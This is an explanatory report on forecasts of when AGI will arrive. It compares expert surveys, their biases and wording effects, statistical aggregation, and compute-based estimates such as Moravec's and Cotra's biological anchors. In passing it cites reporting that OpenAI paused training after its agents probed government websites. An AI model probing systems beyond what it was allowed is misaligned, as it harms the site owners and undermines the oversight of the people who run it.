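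The dates 2039 and 2065 describe how unsure a typical expert is. They don't mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by 2039. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also measured disagreement among experts, using the panel's earlier forecasts on all kinds of questions. Roughly half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts. A typical expert's range therefore leaves out a large part of the spread.

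The LEAP panel's date is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts series. HLMI looks like the harder target, because it includes physical work, such as wiring a house, and the machines have to be cheaper than people. LEAP's AGI can be very poor at manual work and cost five times as much as people. Yet AI researchers at the end of 2024 gave 2042 for HLMI, while the panel gave 2050 for AGI, with over a year more of progress to go on. The panel's condition that AGI be on sale and that most panellists acknowledge it must explain some of the gap. Its membership may explain some too, since economists and policy researchers may expect more obstacles than people who write machine-learning papers. Anyone who quotes either date as expert opinion should therefore name the group that gave it.

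The panel's forecasts of AI's impact have risen slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Most people barely changed their forecasts, and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than a full level.

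Murphy and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert in the 2026 round put the chance of it arriving by 2039 at one in four, whereas some laboratory leaders expect it by 2027.

### A direct question about superintelligence

The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026 about when superintelligence would arrive, using roughly the usual definition. All of them had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints without peer review. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article from Playtech, reports the results. About 6 per cent said superintelligence already exists, 21 per cent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 per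 cent thought it might take more than 25 years.

Their answers about AGI were much bolder. About 22 per cent said it already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years, so about two-thirds expected it to exist by late 2031. Just under 4 per cent thought nobody could build it. A quarter said AI systems can already improve themselves with little human help.

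These figures are weak evidence. The 6 per cent who believe superintelligence has arrived are six people. Even if the 103 were a random sample of researchers, the 22 per cent who see AGI today could easily be 14 or 30 per cent of the field. Each person picked a single time band and gave no probability. Two-thirds expected AGI within five years, and more than half said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent held both views. They must expect the breakthrough very soon, think it has already happened, or have answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

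The definition probably explains much of the gap between this poll and the larger surveys. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. A researcher could think that today's systems meet that definition and still give 2042 as the date for machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people. The timing may also matter, since Portfolio's article on the AI Impacts results noted that industry insiders had raised the alarm about AI almost every day in the preceding weeks.

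### Who is missing

Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys. Grace's team finds its respondents through papers published at six venues, and according to Portfolio the team acknowledges that these companies have published less and less there. If the missing researchers share their leaders' expectations, including them would make the forecast date earlier. The shift might be small, because the list already has about 20,000 people. But the missing researchers may have worked with systems that nobody outside the companies had seen, and averaging their answers with everyone else's would obscure what they learned.

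Non-respondents are a far larger group. In December 2024, Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10 per cent, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 the response rate was 15 per cent. At that rate, if half of respondents expected an event by a certain year, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent. Narrowing that range requires finding out how non-respondents differ from respondents.

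In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, Grace argues that the researchers who responded don't differ much from those who didn't. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not tell that some questions would be about catastrophe. Her team paid respondents about $50 each to bring in people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end. On the low response rate, she cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 per cent. From that analysis, she expected only about 10 per cent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Another team's 2025 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4 per cent.

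Her team also looked up demographic details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia took part at 84 per cent of the average rate. The second gap matters more for dates, because respondents who studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. This suggests that correcting the sample would make the forecast date earlier.

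This is a good answer to the suspicion that alarmed people are overrepresented in the survey, but a weaker one on dates. Grace's strongest check looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents, but that result doesn't show when they expect HLMI. Demographic data also can't show whether people declined to take the survey because of their opinions. Grace knows of a few who did, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could make up about 10 per cent of non-respondents, although she doubts that the figure is so high.

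To check whether sceptics had been less likely to respond, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Only three replied. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it decades later. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that sceptics had stayed away, but three replies are too few to support much of a conclusion.

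The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, declined to take part and let Müller and Bostrom print his reason: "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." The invitation to the most cited authors had asked for an answer "even (or especially)" from people who found the exercise futile, but people who share Dreyfus's view have little reason to respond.

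At the AI@50 conference, 41 per cent of the audience chose "never" in a vote held in the room. Six years later, only 4 per cent of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's emailed questionnaire chose "never" when asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence. The questions differed, since AI@50 asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is harder than doing most jobs, the standard in the later survey. Still, a tenfold difference is what one would expect if people who reject the whole idea tend to delete the email. People who find "human-level" too vague to mean anything have no suitable answer even if they respond, because choosing "never" accepts that the question makes sense.

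## How much of the spread comes from the wording of the question?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the forecast date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace's team often gives variants of a question to different random subsets of respondents, so the people who gave the two dates should hold similar views on average. The 69-year gap must therefore come mostly from the questions.

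### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years in each of their first three surveys. It was widest in 2022, at 104 years, and shrank to 56 years in the fourth survey (2042 versus 2098). According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team still couldn't explain the gap.

The gap is already present in the raw answers to the 2023 survey, so statistical processing didn't create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out those answers in full. Among people asked how likely each event was within twenty years, the median answer was 30 per cent for HLMI and 2 per cent for FAOL.

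One possible cause is an instruction that came only with the HLMI question, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or an economic collapse might then give a later date for FAOL, but they would have to think such a disruption very likely to explain the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the chance of FAOL within twenty years is at least the chance of undisrupted science multiplied by the chance of HLMI given undisrupted science. A person who held both median answers could therefore put the chance of undisrupted science no higher than 2/30, or about 7 per cent. With the average answers, 12.3 and 34.7 per cent, the limit is 35 per cent. It is hard to believe that many AI researchers think disruption is that likely.

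The order of the questions may matter more. Before people were asked about FAOL, they had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Thinking about the hardest cases may have made them more cautious than people who were given only the phrase "every task". Grace's team could test this by leaving out the preliminary questions for half of the respondents.

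After trying out the questions on people, Grace and colleagues also suggested in the preprint of the 2023 results that respondents might picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated don't fit this well. Computer and mathematical work got the most answers, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which involves a lot of physical work, came third with 56.

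The other suggestion was that people took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. The question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", but Sarma and colleagues, in their review of AGI forecasts, describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can read the question that way, some people who spent a quarter of an hour on the survey probably did too. We don't know how many did, so this explanation is no more settled than the others.

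Grace's team asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 for full automation of labour (FAOL). This is some indirect evidence that the HLMI date is closer to what researchers believe, but each answer covers only one area of AI, and a field can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

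### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts also asks every question about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents say in how many years they think the event will have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having happened. The other half get fixed years and give the chance that the event will have happened by then. Each person gets only one format, to avoid confusion.

The table gives the median answers from 2023 as Adamczewski reports them. The ranges in brackets leave out the lowest and highest 15 per cent of answers.

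| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10 to 95%) | Not asked |
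| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% (0 to 60%) |

People asked to name years put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while people asked to name probabilities put it 40 years away. After Grace's team fitted curves to the answers, the figures were 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop still seems real, since even 34 years is less than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years.

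The effect also appears in forecasts about retail salespeople. When respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of full automation by 2043. Of those asked to name the year for a 50 per cent chance, about 85 per cent chose 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format gives more accurate forecasts, and they weight the two equally. The results may differ because asking for the year when the chance reaches 90 per cent implies that there is such a year. Respondents given fixed years can answer 0 per cent, and the median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0 per cent.

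Forecasters disagree widely even when they answer the same question. When people were asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, the middle 70 per cent of answers ran from 2030 to 2073, or 7 to 50 years away. This 43-year range is wider than the 17-year difference between the two question formats, but narrower than the 69-year difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

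### From three answers to one date

Grace's team calculated the group's date of 2047 from sets of three answers. Nobody in the survey drew a curve or gave the group's date directly.

1. Each respondent's answers become three points on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. For example, someone might give a 10 per cent chance after 5 years, 50 per cent after 20 and 90 per cent after 50.
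2. A computer fits a gamma distribution to the points. This is a family of smooth curves that start at zero and rise towards 100 per cent, *F*(*t*) = γ(*k*, *t*/*θ*)/Γ(*k*), where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The number *k* sets the shape and *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis. The computer picks the *k* and *θ* that make the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.
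3. For each future year, the team takes the average of all the respondents' curves. If one person's curve stands at 10 per cent in 2040 and another's at 70 per cent, their average for 2040 is 40 per cent.
4. The year in which the average curve crosses 50 per cent is the group's date.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of the points but usually misses the third. In the example above the miss is small, since a curve through the last two points reaches 10 per cent after about five and a half years instead of five. Other answers are badly distorted. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, which removes nearly all of that person's doubt. This happens partly because the fit uses squared differences, which treat an error from 90 to 99.98 per cent the same as an equally large error near 50 per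 cent.

Using the gamma distribution makes almost no difference to the date, although it looks like the most questionable step in the calculation. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15 per cent of the fits were extremely poor, but the average curve hardly moved when he replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points.

The choice of average matters more. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean time until a 10 per cent chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40. Grace's team avoids this by averaging probabilities, while Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year. Suppose that five people put the chance of an event by 2060 at 0, 1, 5, 60 and 95 per cent. The mean is 32 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. The mean is higher because it reflects how confident the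 minority is, which doesn't affect the median.

For most events in the survey, the median curve starts lower than the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the median makes the group look more certain about the date. FAOL is the extreme case. Adamczewski looked at the chances respondents gave for 2080 and 2100 and found one cluster near zero and another near 100 per cent, with no typical view in between for the mean or the median to describe.

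His other big change was to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each question equal weight. The table compares the results. Its figures for the original method come from his own rerun, which puts the FAOL median at 2110 instead of the published 2116.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
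| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The new middle date of 2073 comes from pooling the two questions. Taken separately, each question's median year is much the same under either method. Using medians moves the late end of the curve earlier, so the pooled date for an 80 per cent chance, 2103, is earlier than both of the original dates. Adamczewski was moderately confident that pooling was an improvement, but had very little confidence that using medians was. He also recommended showing how far individuals differ. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1 to 60 per cent.

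His practical reason for pooling was that readers mostly see the earlier date. Of seven academic works he found that cited the 2023 survey and gave a date from it, six reported only HLMI and one reported both HLMI and FAOL. He also pointed out that Grace's team already pools answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, even though those answers differ, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle should also reject the 2047 date.

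That reply is only partly convincing. Fixed years and fixed probabilities are clearly two ways of asking about one event, but respondents may have understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different events. If they did, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. The 2073 date is still a good reason to be wary of treating 2047 as the researchers' considered view, because it shows that a defensible analysis of the same answers can give a date 26 years later.

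### Dates that assume the event will happen

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert date of 2050 for AGI applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the date leaves out part of the forecasters' doubt.

If these numbers came from one person, that person's chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent, so their date for even odds would be later than 2050. It would come when the conditional curve reaches 62.5 per cent, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 50 per cent. The experts' conditional curve is at 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065. If it rises evenly between those years, it reaches 62.5 per cent in about 2057 or 2058.

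| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The correction grows quickly as doubt increases. A forecaster with the same conditional curve who gave agreement before 2100 only a 60 per cent chance would not reach a 50 per cent probability until well after 2065.

Multiplying a panel's two median answers doesn't always give its median overall chance, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. For example, three panellists might put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 100, 80 and 30 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 20, 50 and 90 per cent. Multiplying the medians gives 40 per cent, but the panellists' overall chances are 20, 40 and 27 per cent, with a median of 27. Multiplying the medians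 does work if the people who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, which is probably the more common pattern. So 2057 is a reasonable estimate, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

### Forecasting what other people will say

Because the question is about agreement among the panel, each panellist has to forecast what the other panellists will think as well as how machines will progress.

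There is a good argument for using a majority vote to decide whether AGI has arrived. AGI has no agreed test, and a forecast is of little use if nobody can ever check it. A vote requires neither a judge nor a benchmark that machines might master while still failing at real jobs.

The argument against a panel vote is that it may come years after AGI does. A panellist who is sure that AGI will exist in 2032, but who expects colleagues not to recognise it until 2040, should answer 2040. It is also unknown who will be on the panel by then. If the voters are forecasters themselves, they have a motive to recognise AGI in the year they predicted, to protect their records.

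Researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. In the 2023 survey, Grace's team asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10 per cent said "a lot", while 46 per cent said "a moderate amount" and 44 per cent said "not much". Yet answers to a single question about HLMI commonly differed by decades. This suggests that many researchers think their own date is more typical than it is, though "a lot" is too vague to prove that they misjudged their peers.

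The vote also depends on how respondents understand the question. The institute's question sets the threshold at a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the same report describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could reach the first threshold years before the second, so quoting 2050 with the footnote's definition makes the experts' forecast sound bolder than it was.

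These objections are serious for anyone who wants to know when a machine will first have the abilities in question, but matter less to a government that wants to know when experts will broadly accept that AGI has arrived.

### Undisrupted science and deliberate pauses

The HLMI dates depend on science continuing "without major negative disruption", and it isn't clear whether this rules out a deliberate slowdown of AI. A treaty that halted the training of new models for ten years would be a major disruption, but people disagree about whether it would be a negative one. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey 34 per cent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly, 34 per cent preferred a faster pace and 29 per cent the current one. Two respondents with the same expectations about a treaty could therefore give different dates if only one of them took the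 instruction to rule it out.

The instruction to think about feasibility leaves it unclear whether deliberate delays count. Grace's team called a narrower task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make a machine do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. Under that rule, shelving a finished system doesn't delay the date, but stopping training can, because the company may never learn how to build the system.

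OpenAI deliberately paused training twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing the pace of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown. The researchers who gave 2042 and the panellists who gave 2050 answered before these events.

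An open-ended pause could greatly change a forecast of 2027, though a delay of two weeks makes no difference to one of 2042. Readers of any early date therefore now need to know whether the forecaster assumed no deliberate slowdown. A forecaster might give 2030 as the median for AGI without a slowdown, and a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 with one. If they think a slowdown is 10 per cent likely, their overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 46 per cent. If the events of 2026 persuade them that a slowdown is 40 per cent likely, the overall chance falls to 34 per cent, but the published date is still 2030 because it assumes no slowdown. If developers do slow down and 2030 passes without AGI, nobody can say whether the forecast was wrong, because its condition was never met.

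## How do assumptions about hardware move the date?

Forecasters who start from hardware show how they reach their dates, which most survey respondents do not. They estimate how much computing power a human mind needs, project the growth of computing power, and find the year when supply meets that need. This is the oldest systematic way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. The dates it produces can range from the late 2020s to the 2120s, depending on the need and growth rate a forecaster assumes.

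### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job.

1. The retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image and handles about ten images a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
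3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second (a 1 followed by 14 zeros).

He then estimated that a machine of that power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, because computer performance was doubling every year by the late 1990s. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough by about 2008, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

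The third step is the weakest, because it assumes the rest of the brain works like the retina. Moravec looked for support in chess. He estimated that the computer Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's power when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

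In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after he expected the hardware to be cheap.

He had also changed his estimate several times. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed the changes himself.

| When | Operations a second | Machine he had in mind | Date for the hardware |
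|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories receive | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The date slipped by more than forty years, mostly because the assumption about who would pay for the hardware changed. In 1974 Moravec had charted transistor prices falling a hundredfold every decade. At that pace, the hundredfold rise in the estimated need for computing power adds ten years, and cutting the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000 adds another 32.

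### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so technology progresses exponentially and the rate of growth itself rises. When one kind of hardware can't be improved further, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Moravec saw the same pattern in a century of computer prices. Performance doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

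In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020 and 10²⁶ calculations a second by 2045. The machine intelligence created in 2045 would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. His date for the singularity is therefore the year when computing reaches a quantity he chose, and it depends on the computing that $1,000 buys growing about 2.5-fold a year for 25 years.

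The law describes an observed trend and offers a plausible explanation for it, but it doesn't guarantee that the next kind of hardware will arrive on time. By 2020, computing power per dollar was behind Kurzweil's schedule. A leading AI chip then did about 10¹⁴ operations a second for roughly $10,000, or 10¹³ for $1,000, which was a thousandth of his figure. Consumer graphics cards were better value, so the gap was smaller for an ordinary buyer. A thousandfold shortfall takes seven or eight years to make up if computing power per dollar grows 2.5-fold a year, but about twenty if it grows 1.4-fold.

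### Running a brain and training one

The price of that chip comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He thought 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) was plausibly enough, based on estimates that start from what the brain's cells and connections do. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because it may differ from the rest of the brain and nobody knows how much computing it takes to copy everything it does. Some newer models of the retina's neurons also implied higher figures than Moravec's.

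He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He stressed that he was not a neuroscientist and that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low figures. The estimate also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does.

Carlsmith gave no date, and his figures show why knowing the hardware needed to run a mind isn't enough to predict one. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already did about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of his plausible range, but it was not intelligent. A mind also needs software, which in modern AI has to be trained. One image classifier he cites needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

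### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computing it would take to train a mind. Her 2020 report forecasts transformative AI, which she defined as a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Such a model could fall well short of superintelligence. According to a 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, she used the brain to make six guesses, or "biological anchors", about the training needed.

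The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training computation on how much computation a human brain performs by adulthood. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the total is roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Google used more than that to train its PaLM language model in 2022. Cotra put her median ten thousand times higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP, because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's and because a very low figure would mean that companies had been overlooking something enormously valuable that they could easily build.

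At the other end, the evolution anchor counts all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm, and reached about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If neurons have existed for half a billion years, that total implies about 6,000 operations a second per animal.

Three of the anchors between these extremes start from a neural network that does as much computing as the brain for each second's worth of experience. Their needs differ because of the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer at once. One that runs a company might have to wait years, and each lesson then costs years of computing. Roughly,

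training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons.

The genome anchor also uses a brain's worth of computing and a long horizon, but gives the model only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Seconds per lesson | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Not used | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 | 10³² | 15% |
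| Genome | Years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1,000 to a million (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A million to a billion (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Not used | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. To turn these estimates into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and about a 78 per cent chance by 2100.

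These weights are judgements, and readers can substitute their own. Cotra thought the horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty. She also thought the model's probability of arrival was too high by early dates, because it ignores obstacles such as regulation, and too low by late dates, because researchers will probably have found other routes by then.

### From FLOP to years

If computing grows by the same factor every year, the wait is

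years = log(needed ÷ present) ÷ log(yearly growth).

Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a mind needs 10²⁹, which is 200 times as much. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, it will reach that size in log 200 ÷ log 5 = 2.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 3.3 years.

The table illustrates, but does not forecast, how long the wait would be under three possible compute requirements. The lowest is a little above Cotra's lifetime anchor, the middle one is between her medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors, and the highest is her evolution anchor.

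| Yearly growth | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 16 years | 64 years | 98 years |
| 3.6-fold | 4 years | 17 years | 26 years |
| 5-fold | 3 years | 13 years | 20 years |

Training computing that grows 1.4-fold a year doubles every two years, which is roughly what a fixed budget buys as chips improve. Much faster growth requires developers to spend more or train for longer. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, uses Epoch AI's data to put the recent growth of training computing at 3.6-fold a year.

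The starting value is also assumed, but it matters less than the growth rate. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and six years of 3.6-fold growth a year would bring that to about 2 × 10²⁶, so 5 × 10²⁶ is a reasonable guess for 2026. If the true figure were ten times higher, every date would be about 17 months earlier at fivefold growth a year and nearly seven years earlier at 1.4-fold.

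The same rule applies to errors in estimating how much computing is needed. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 13 powers of ten apart. That gap amounts to 19 years if computing grows fivefold a year, and 89 years if it grows 1.4-fold. The faster people expect computing to grow, the less they need to agree about the brain to agree roughly on a date. These figures assume that the requirement stays fixed, but better algorithms lower it every year, which this report treats as part of software.

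### Can the growth last?

Moravec describes two waves of warnings from engineers that chip progress would end, one in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, and another in 1996, when they were nearing 0.1 micrometres. He points out that progress sped up after the first wave, because solutions had existed in research laboratories for years. A new warning therefore deserves some suspicion.

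Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades it went together with Dennard scaling, in which engineers lowered the voltage in step with the size of the transistors, so smaller transistors ran faster and used less power. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower voltages this way, and clock speeds stopped climbing. Moore's law continued, and engineers have since used the extra transistors mainly to have chips do more operations in parallel. Such chips are well suited to training neural networks, which is one reason the end of Dennard scaling did relatively little to slow AI.

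Transistors can't keep shrinking for ever either. If their finest details are now about 10 nanometres across, they are some 30 atoms wide. Shrinking them to a single atom would fit about 900 times as many into the same area. That is about ten doublings, or twenty years of progress at one doubling every two years, and transistors would leak too much current to work long before they reached that size. Cotra's millionfold fall in price needs twenty halvings over fifty years. Much of that fall would have to come from stacked chips, specialised designs or devices that nobody yet manufactures.

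Money may run out sooner. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so if spending on a training run cannot exceed 1% of it, the ceiling is $300 billion. If the largest run costs $1 billion today, spending can rise 300-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better chips account for 1.4-fold of that, spending must grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it would reach the ceiling in about four and a half years.

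| What happens | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth never slows | 3 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| Spending reaches its ceiling, chips keep improving | 3 years | 47 years | 81 years |
| Spending reaches its ceiling, chips stop improving today | 4 years | Never | Never |

Neither limit matters much to a forecaster who thinks little computation is needed, because the money lasts long enough. For a forecaster in the middle of Cotra's range, the spending ceiling alone adds more than thirty years. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that her whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. The table shows that this objection is right about the high anchors but nearly irrelevant to the low ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that AGI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, which is true only if AGI needs little computation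 or algorithms keep reducing the amount it needs.

Spending in 2026 suggests that the ceiling isn't far off. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. That is more than 2 per cent of American output, though it pays for data centres of every kind, not just one training run. Developers can still devote a larger share of their chips to a single run, or let it run for longer. But another fivefold rise in total spending would take it to about 12 per cent of output, and it is hard to see who would pay for that before AI had transformed the economy. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the likely start of a slowdown at around 2029, close to the date in the illustration.

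Electricity is a tighter constraint on any particular run. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. At a trillion operations per joule, about the efficiency of good AI chips of the mid-2020s, it would need more than three years to perform 10²⁹ FLOP. With chips three times as efficient, four or five such sites could finish in three months. Building them takes land, grid connections and permits, so the need for power could easily delay an early date by a year or more. At today's efficiency, 10³⁶ FLOP would take nearly ten thousand years of the whole world's electricity, so anyone who thinks a mind needs that much is also counting on far better chips or algorithms.

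Physics limits how little energy a computer can use. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A chip that does a trillion operations per joule uses about 350 million times as much per operation. An ideal machine that erased one bit per operation could in principle close that gap, but ordinary chips have less room to improve because each of their operations erases many bits.

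- 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 80 kilowatt-hours, roughly the battery of a large electric car.
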